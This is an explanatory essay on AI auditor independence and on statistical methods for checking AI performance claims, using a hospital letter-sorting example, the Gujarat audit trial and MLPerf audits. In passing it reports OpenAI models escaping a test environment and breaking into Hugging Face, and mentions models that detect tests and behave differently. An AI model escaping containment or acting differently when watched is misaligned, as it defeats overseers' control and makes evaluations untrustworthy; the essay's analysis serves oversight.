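AI companies are obvious next employers for the people who evaluate them, and an assessor who hopes to join a company may go easy on it. Friendships can have a similar effect. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

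Companies can influence even evaluators they don't pay, because they control access to their models. They show outsiders their unreleased models voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this is why evaluators accept short testing periods and limited access. Testers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. An evaluator may soften its criticism to protect the relationship, and may miss problems that only the unfinished tests would have exposed.

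Companies also influence what their employees tell an auditor. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, interviews will yield less if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

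A company that controls publication can shape an audit's findings after the auditor has reached them. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, usually through contracts the public never sees. Readers then can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. With that power, the maker of the sorting software could commission three audits and show the hospital only the best one.

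Milad Pira, a professor at California State University, Bakersfield, says in KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* that independence depends on "whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences", and that knowing who pays isn't enough to judge it. But payment is one of the easiest ways to impose consequences, and economists have measured the effects of changing how auditors are paid.

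### The trial in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, at least some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples they reported.

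Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly chose 233 for the new scheme and left 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that plants under the old scheme reported paying.
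- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For comparison, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old scheme, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low readings. Auditors under the new scheme were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false pass, a reduction of about 80%.

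Nine audit firms worked under both schemes in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two schemes, so the new scheme did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for plants far above the limit.

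The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the data suggests the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its auditor. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, and if the fee were too low, nobody would collect the samples.

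### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But the incentive they studied also exists in AI, and safeguards on paper are weak there too. Gujarat had certification, rotation and a threat of disqualification, yet more than a quarter of its ordinary audits contained a false pass.

The hospital could copy most of the scheme. It could draw an auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, pay a fixed price that covers the full work, and ask a second panel of clinicians to regrade a random fifth of the letters without seeing the auditor's grades. If the hospital paid the auditor, the maker would lose its leverage, but the hospital would gain some. The hospital might want a bad result to get out of its contract, so the regrading would still be useful.

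The Gujarat scheme is less suited to audits of the most advanced models. The colleges could repeat a reading because everyone measured the same pollutants in the same way. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions about whether a model would help someone plan a cyberattack, and a supervisor could not tell from the disagreement alone that either conclusion was false. Repeat checks would still work for the parts of an audit with an agreed method, such as rerunning a fixed set of tests on the same version of a model.

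Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same job. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified for the same task. AI evaluators specialise, so there might be only a handful to choose from for a biology evaluation.

An evaluator may depend on an AI company more for access to its next model than for money. A central pool would do little to reduce that dependence unless someone other than the company guaranteed access. The plants cut their pollution because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Without a comparable penalty, more honest audits of AI companies might produce better information without changing the companies' behaviour.

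### Lessons from finance

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. In response, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put auditors of public companies under a non-profit overseer and restricted the other services they could sell to their audit clients. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

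At least one firm evaluating an AI company already does other business with that company. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. NPR reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and that neither side's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Accenture could lose that business as well as the evaluation fee if it fell out with Anthropic, though this doesn't show that its evaluators will be lenient.

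Credit rating agencies show what can happen when clients can shop around. Before 2008, banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would take the bundle to a more compliant one. The penalties for inaccurate ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while refusing to give banks the ratings they wanted would have lost an agency customers immediately.

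Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that tried to measure this bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, and that differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

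Scholl adds that accountants rarely face serious consequences for mistakes. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. Andersen's customers abandoned it after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

### The AI evaluators of 2026

A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers. Most are small compared with the leading AI companies, which employ thousands. CNBC reports that METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

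Funding for AI evaluators began to grow quickly in 2026. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round the same month.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It took none when OpenAI brought in two METR staff and a contractor to help investigate how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR does get free use of AI companies' products, and says that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said it was also talking to METR and other non-profits that plan to try out parts of the same arrangement with their own money.

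An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies may still be funded by donors with ties to them. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, steers about a third of AI safety funding. The organisation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. This connection is not evidence that a donor has influenced any particular finding.

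Skilled evaluators and independent funding are both scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so they have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Independent tests can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have had to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

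### The AEF-1 conditions

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on terms among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering the independence, access and transparency of such work. The standard includes a list of questions about an evaluation's conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily, and some publish their answers.

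SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, made such a disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, but SecureBio then received only four.

The disclosure shows that SecureBio had a fifth of the suggested time to test Astra, so a reader should put little weight on a finding that Astra lacked some ability. It did not get SecureBio any more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". A voluntary standard changes this only if most evaluators refuse to work below it. For now, the standard mainly helps readers. Before signing a contract, a hospital could ask its own auditor similar questions: how many days the work needs, how many the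 maker has allowed, what the auditor earns from the maker, and who can stop publication.

### Proposed remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have been $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. They say this is in the same range as the average audit fees paid by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

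A joint fund among rivals may raise concerns under competition law, so Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Companies can also stop paying into a voluntary fund when they dislike the results, which is a harder problem. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would need a law. Anthropic itself says that money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A fund would not secure access either, so Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

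Having an outside body assign auditors would go further and stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove auditors' reason to compete, and with it the pressure to invent better tests. An outside body could still reward accuracy, as in Gujarat, where auditors could not compete for clients but could earn 50% more per audit by being accurate. Such a bonus works only where someone can check accuracy soon after the audit. For rare and severe harms, the outside body could instead reward auditors for finding faults that a second team confirms, though this might encourage them to exaggerate minor ones.

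Insurers could be better clients than AI companies because they lose money when an auditor misses a fault. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect vehicles and much else. AI is harder to insure, since one faulty model can cause losses in many countries at once, and some insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Koivula and Tlaie reply that strong liability laws would make companies want this insurance. But an insurer has little reason to pay for investigating harms that exceed its maximum payout.

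Cooling-off periods cover auditors' past and future jobs. Under California's new laws, an auditor can't take a job with a company for 12 months after auditing its system, KERO reported. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Given the shortage Bloomfield describes, strict rules could exclude the few people who understand the systems. A year's wait seems tolerable, especially if former employees may still explain the technology to the audit team without judging it. But a cooling-off period doesn't cover shares that a former employee still holds, which need a separate rule.

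Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the overseer that the United States set up after Enron. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would compete with auditors and AI companies for the same scarce experts, and auditors could easily ignore it if its penalties were small. In Gujarat, though, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings. A supervisor could likewise start by rerunning a random sample of each auditor's tests without warning, and would need far fewer staff than the auditors.

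### Should governments license private verifiers?

Some policy writers would combine several of these ideas in a market of licensed verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed one version in 2023, and Fathom has a similar plan. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether companies meet them. In Fathom's version, developers could choose to join, and those who passed would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

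The case for this rests partly on speed and expertise. Governments would decide how much safety they want, which is a political question, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests. Freedman also argues that without government oversight, evaluators will come to depend on the AI companies for revenue and begin "rubber-stamping stuff".

Scholl thinks that a licence would not prevent this, because the US government certified the credit rating agencies too. Verifiers that have to win clients will offer the least checking the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as they can. In many markets buyers would resist, because they would suffer the harm themselves, as a building's owner does if it burns down. Buyers of AI may welcome a light check, because much of the potential harm would fall on other people. Scholl also doubts that licensing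 can keep factual questions out of politics, and notes that Fathom's plan, unlike Hadfield and Clark's, has no private regulator that can impose meaningful penalties without dropping the client and losing its fees.

Scholl has the stronger argument about incentives, and the evidence from Gujarat's certified auditors supports it. But the trial also showed that private auditors can report honestly when someone other than the company being audited assigns them, pays them and checks a sample of their work. A licence could require these conditions. The remaining disagreement is whether governments would impose them, since companies and verifiers would both prefer an ordinary market.

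California has started with a looser version. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers and, from 2029, a compulsory register for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not judge their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would likely impair their objectivity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote the registration law, acknowledged in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) that a conflict remains because evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. The laws do not require companies to be audited, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm. This gives companies a reason to seek audits and a stronger reason to prefer lenient auditors.

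## Measuring performance and reliability

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can misjudge the maker's 1% claim. The auditor may grade too few letters, collect them from too few places, or rely on a grader that makes more mistakes than the sorting system. The auditor can work out how much each of these problems matters with fairly simple arithmetic, most of it before opening any letters.

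### Average performance and reliability

Average performance covers accuracy, speed and cost over a set of cases. Speed and cost depend on load. Software that sorts a letter in three seconds when few arrive may take a minute when 600 arrive at once on a Monday, and a weekly average would not show the delay. Engineers therefore often set limits on response time at a percentile. A limit at the 99th percentile requires 99 of every 100 requests to finish within that time.

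Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose each sorts 90 of 100 test letters correctly on average. The first gets the same ten letters wrong every time, while the second has a 90% chance of getting each letter right on each attempt. Over five runs, the first system sorts 90 letters correctly every time, and the second only about 59.

The two faults need different remedies. If the steady system's ten failures are all handwritten letters, staff can sort handwritten letters themselves. The erratic system's failures follow no such pattern, but the hospital could run it five times on each letter and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time. An auditor who runs each test once can't tell the hospital which kind of system it has.

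Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed measures for these differences in AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats
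- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong
- safety, or how often the agent breaks its rules and how bad the consequences are

Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

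Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most models handled it well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when they reworded the request. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones.

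Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks, each with a single way of connecting the model to its tools, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Their overall score also depends on how they weighted its parts, as they acknowledge. They left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did something catastrophic the other 1% would still look fine on average.

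An auditor does not need a combined score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins. The hospital might require that a letter scanned twice goes to the same pile at least 99.5% of the time, and that poor scans at most double the miss rate. A high score on one requirement then could not make up for failing the other.

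### How many letters are enough

If an auditor tests the system on 1,000 urgent letters and it misses none, its true miss rate could still be above zero. A system that misses one urgent letter in 2,000 would often get through 1,000 without a miss. If the miss rate is p and the letters are independent, the chance of no misses in n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. It is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for 1,000 letters it is about 0.3%.

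If the auditor checks 1,000 letters and finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have seen at least one miss more than 95% of the time. The hospital receives about 1,000 urgent letters a year, so the same formula gives the time it would need to collect enough letters to support stricter claims.

| Miss rate the auditor wants to rule out | Urgent letters needed, with no misses | Time to collect them at this hospital |
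|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | About 300 | Under four months |
| 0.3% or more | About 1,000 | One year |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 | Three years |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) or more | About 30,000 | 30 years |

Real systems miss some letters, and each miss raises the bound. With four misses in 1,000, the upper bound is about 0.9%, which still supports the maker's claim. Five misses raise it to just over 1%. A system whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit the maker promised, would miss five or more letters in such a test more often than not. The auditor would then have to report that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, even though the claim is true. If the hospital wants a test that a good system will usually pass, it needs a larger sample.

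These bounds concern letters the auditor hasn't seen. If the claim covers only January to March, and clinicians grade every urgent letter from those months, the auditor can count the misses. Sampling error arises when the auditor grades only some of the letters, or when the hospital uses the result to predict misses in April.

The formula also assumes that the letters are independent. Letters from one family doctor's clinic share a template, a scanner and a style of writing, so a system that misreads one is likely to misread others. Suppose the auditor estimates the share of all letters sorted correctly by grading ten from each of 50 referring clinics, and the system sorts 90% of these 500 correctly. If the 500 were independent, the margin of error would be 2.6 percentage points.

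A standard measure of the overlap is the within-clinic correlation, which is 0 if results for letters from the same clinic are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all the same. If it is 0.3 here, the auditor divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7. The 500 letters then carry as much information as about 135 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 5.1 points, so the true accuracy might be as low as 85% or as high as 95%.

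Grading more letters from the same clinics hardly helps. If the auditor graded 100 from each, the 5,000 letters would be equivalent to 163 independent ones, and no number of extra letters would raise that above 167. Adding clinics would help more, unless the hospital only ever receives letters from those 50. In that case the auditor has covered them all, and differences between clinics no longer add uncertainty to the average.

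An auditor who asks a chatbot 100 questions five times each can easily mistakenly base the margin of error on all 500 answers. This makes the result look more certain than it is, because the audit still covers only 100 different questions.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Clinicians can't read 10,000 letters, so an auditor may have a language model grade the system's sorting decisions. Suppose the system puts 1% of letters in the wrong pile, and the grader catches 90% of those errors but also wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions. Out of 10,000 letters, the grader flags 90 of the 100 errors and 198 of the 9,900 correct decisions. Those 288 flags give a measured error rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Correct decisions outnumber errors 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false flags can produce more flags than the real errors do.

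*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For error rates, it works out as:

true error rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the hospital, that is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), which gives back 1%.

The auditor has to estimate the catch rate and the false-flag rate by having clinicians regrade a sample, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected error rate substantially. If the true false-flag rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected error rate would be 0.4%. If it were 1.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.6%. To estimate the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point, clinicians have to check about 3,000 correct decisions, which uses up much of the labour that the grader saves.

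*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting a measured error rate for the grader's mistakes becomes unstable when the denominator in the correction is small, as it is for a weak grader. The denominator is the share of errors the grader catches minus the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags. If a grader catches half the errors and flags 30% of the correct decisions, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

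The sample that clinicians regrade also has to resemble the letters in the audit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to 35 accuracy scores for AI graders, and 30 of them came out above 100%. More data would not have helped, because the error rates came from the full test set, while most of the scores were for easier subsets, where the graders' error rates were lower. An auditor would make the same mistake by measuring a grader's error rates on smudged scans and using them to correct results for typed letters.

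Another method relies less on the grader. The auditor starts from the error rate in the letters that clinicians graded, then adjusts it by the difference between the grader's results on the full set and on those same letters. The auditor chooses how much of the adjustment to apply to reduce the uncertainty, which limits a poor grader's influence. A simpler approach might be enough for the hospital. Clinicians could reread all 288 flagged letters in a day or two, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the grader missed.

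Answer keys can be wrong too. In the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, an earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they dropped those tasks, measured accuracy rose for all the agents, and the agents' confidence matched their results better. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

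*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined software whose failure could kill people. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But a single machine would need about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours.

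In their analysis, if an observer knows nothing else about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). A year without a serious failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of a second such year. An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from that reason and not from the test. The paper is about conventional software, but its argument doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so it also applies to trained models.

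Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, multiplying the amount of testing by nearly 12 multiplied the average time between failures by less than four.

Evidence from outside the test adds only limited assurance. If a maker's development method has produced eight dependable products out of eight, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the ninth will be dependable at (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%. A second, independently built system could check the first. If each missed 1% of urgent letters independently, both would miss only one in 10,000. But the two systems will tend to miss the same letters, such as smudged ones, so the combined rate will be higher, and measuring it directly would again take tens of thousands of letters.

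Self-driving cars present the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any could be enough to show that the cars did no worse on those measures.

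Waymo's driverless cars had traveled 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026. The company reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about three instead of 50. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the mileage is still short of the 275 million miles needed to assess deaths alone, so even a record with no deaths would not meet the 95% confidence standard.

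For this comparison, Waymo takes its human crash figures from police records for the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways. It adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but can't fully adjust for the time of day. Drivers fail to report some crashes, and Waymo doesn't correct for this among serious crashes, so the human record for those probably looks better than it was. The analysis is the company's own, although it uses crash reports that a federal regulator requires and methods published in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo (2026) adds that the results held up as the service expanded into airports and new cities, which is some evidence that they don't depend on a few easy streets. The main drawback for an auditor is that nobody could collect these data until the cars were on public roads.

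Statistical forecasting is meant to estimate rare failures before a model is released. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a chatbot is to give an unwanted response to each test query, even when the chance is tiny. It then fits a curve to the highest probabilities and extends it to the far larger number of queries the model will receive in use. This can reveal risks that pass-or-fail results would miss.

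The forecast depends on future queries resembling past ones, and on the curve still fitting at extremes beyond those in the test. A model that can detect tests and behaves differently during them would break both assumptions. For the sorting software, which gives each letter an urgency score, an auditor could do something similar by counting the urgent letters that scored only just above the cut-off. A large number would be a warning even if no urgent letter fell below it.

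The hospital can often avoid having to prove a tiny miss rate by having a nurse read every letter in the routine pile within two days. A missed letter then usually delays a patient by two days instead of two months, and the auditor can use the logs to check that this reading happens. The nurse will also overlook some letters, probably including some of the hardest, so the auditor should test the nurse's reading too.

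### How the MLPerf audits work

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry consortium, that measures how fast computers run standard AI models. Chip makers and cloud companies submit results and may advertise them, so they have reasons to take shortcuts. MLPerf's compliance tests check whether a computer is producing fast but wrong answers or storing answers to questions it has seen before.

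Timing software normally doesn't record the computer's answers, because recording would slow the computer down. The accuracy check described in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) therefore records answers during a speed run and compares them with answers from a separate accuracy run. To detect stored answers, another test times the computer on repeated questions and on questions that are all different. If the computer answers the repeated questions significantly faster, it is probably reusing earlier work, which the rules forbid. Testers can also swap in a different set of questions.

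In March 2026 MLCommons (2026) added a benchmark based on GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available OpenAI model, that measures speed on summaries of medical articles and accuracy on hard questions in mathematics, science and coding. Using different tasks for the two measurements would have created a loophole, because a system could run the model accurately for one and faster but less accurately for the other. One new test therefore runs the science questions in speed mode. Another requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of a reference version, which would expose a system that saves time by cutting them short. Accuracy on the science questions must be at least 74.95%, and in the server version of the benchmark the 99th-percentile wait for the start of an answer may not exceed three seconds.

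Jiang, in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, sets out how a full audit goes further. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and logs in to the company's machine remotely, or directs the company's staff over a shared screen. A session takes at least four hours and can last several days. The auditor goes through these steps:

1. Compare the processor, memory, accelerator chips and software versions with those in the submission, and check that customers can buy the system.
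2. Choose some or all of the benchmarks, by judgment or at random, and run them again. By convention, a difference of more than 2% in speed is material.
3. Request compliance tests for a subset of the benchmarks.
4. Inspect the code and ask the company to explain its optimisations.

In the last step, the auditor may ask the company to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. This should make the answers much worse but barely change the speed. If the answers stay good, the computer is not calculating them.

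*MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes an even stricter routine for phones, in which independent auditors checked every result. They built the test app themselves, installed it on a factory-reset phone, and accepted a result only if their own figures were within 5% of it.

Rival companies also review each other. Under a 2024 version of MLPerf's rules, every submitter must review at least one other submission, all submitters can see each other's code, and a committee that includes them all settles objections, by vote if necessary. Companies may vote on objections to their own results. The rules describe this as balancing interests rather than avoiding conflicts of interest. The arrangement gives reviewers a strong reason to find faults, which auditors who depend on their clients lack. It would be hard to copy for leading AI models, because developers would have to show rivals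 their code.

Outsiders can't find out what MLPerf audits have caught. The rules keep the committee's deliberations, votes and specific decisions confidential to that round's submitters, and companies can withdraw results before publication. The published tables therefore contain only the remaining results, with no count of those removed. The code becomes public along with the results, so others can look for problems afterwards, and members can challenge a published result if correcting it would lower performance by more than 5%. The audits show that checking computing speed can be routine and precise, but they provide no figures on how common cheating or error is.

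The 2024 rules also listed no compliance tests for two of the benchmarks, a language model and an image generator, which left more of the checking to reviewers and auditors.

### Re-running a sample of the developer's tests

An auditor who reruns some of the developer's tests can find errors that a careful reading of the report would miss, such as the wrong software version, a mistyped figure or a best result chosen from several attempts. Rerunning tests also costs much less than designing new ones. If the auditor chooses which tests to repeat and doesn't announce them in advance, the developer also has a reason to report honestly.

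An auditor looking for widespread problems can use a fairly small sample. Suppose the maker reports 200 tests and ten results are wrong. If the auditor reruns 20 tests picked at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong result is about two in three. With 50, it is about 95%. If only one of the 200 results were wrong, even a sample of 50 would probably miss it, so the auditor should always rerun the few tests that matter most to the conclusion and pick the rest at random.

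The auditor must make sure that the rerun is a new measurement. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) describes a testing system for regulated companies that stores every result. If someone repeats a test with the same settings, the software returns the stored result unless the user switches this feature off, so matching scores are not evidence that the result is repeatable. When checking for a stored result, the software also ignores the settings of the program that runs the model. A test repeated after those settings change could therefore return the old score unless the user gives the run a new name.

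Even a genuine rerun may produce different results without anyone being at fault. Language models can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random choice, because of rounding in the chips and changes in server load. The auditor should repeat a few tests several times and set the tolerance by how much the scores vary. A 2% tolerance works for chip speed but may be too tight for a chatbot.

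A rerun also repeats the developer's choice of test cases, so the auditor still has to ask separately whether the test suits the hospital.

### How well test scores predict performance in use

A test can be large, correctly graded and repeatable, and still give the wrong answer if its cases differ from those the system handles in use. Suppose the sorting system misses 0.5% of typed urgent letters and 4% of handwritten ones. In the maker's test, one letter in ten is handwritten, so the overall miss rate is 0.85% and the claim holds. At the hospital, three letters in ten are handwritten, and the same software misses 1.55%. The auditor can correct for this by measuring each kind of letter separately and weighting the results by the hospital's mix of letters, but only for differences that someone thought to measure. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of the same program can vary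 considerably from one user to another, and knew of no method for predicting its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

Leaked questions also inflate scores. Developers train language models on internet text, which often includes public test questions and discussions of the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect both memory of the questions and the ability to handle new ones. The models that had seen more of the questions were also more sensitive to changes in wording. An auditor can therefore reword the questions without changing their meaning and see whether the score falls. Questions that the developer has never seen are better still, and these can be drawn from the hospital's newest letters.

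Several recent studies have compared benchmark scores with other measures of how useful a model is:

- *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models that did better on ARC-AGI, the abstract reasoning puzzles, were not necessarily the ones people preferred in side-by-side comparisons, or the best at practical tasks such as extracting names from text.
- *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether scores for common sense predict how models do on later tasks that involve understanding what people mean. It controlled for model size and general ability, and found the scores an uneven guide. Newer versions of the benchmarks, reworked to fix known flaws, ranked the models in much the same order and predicted little better.
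- *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented uses of AI in education, healthcare and software engineering. Systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to deliver reliable benefits.

None of these studies shows that scores are useless. People's preferences are a doubtful measure of quality, and the 28 cases are not a random sample, so they can't establish how often good scores lead to poor results. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* is the most informative for an auditor because it checked whether the scores added anything to what general ability already predicted. Its results suggest that an auditor shouldn't accept a test as evidence about a job merely because the test is named after the skill the job requires, and fixing errors in a benchmark doesn't make it relevant either.

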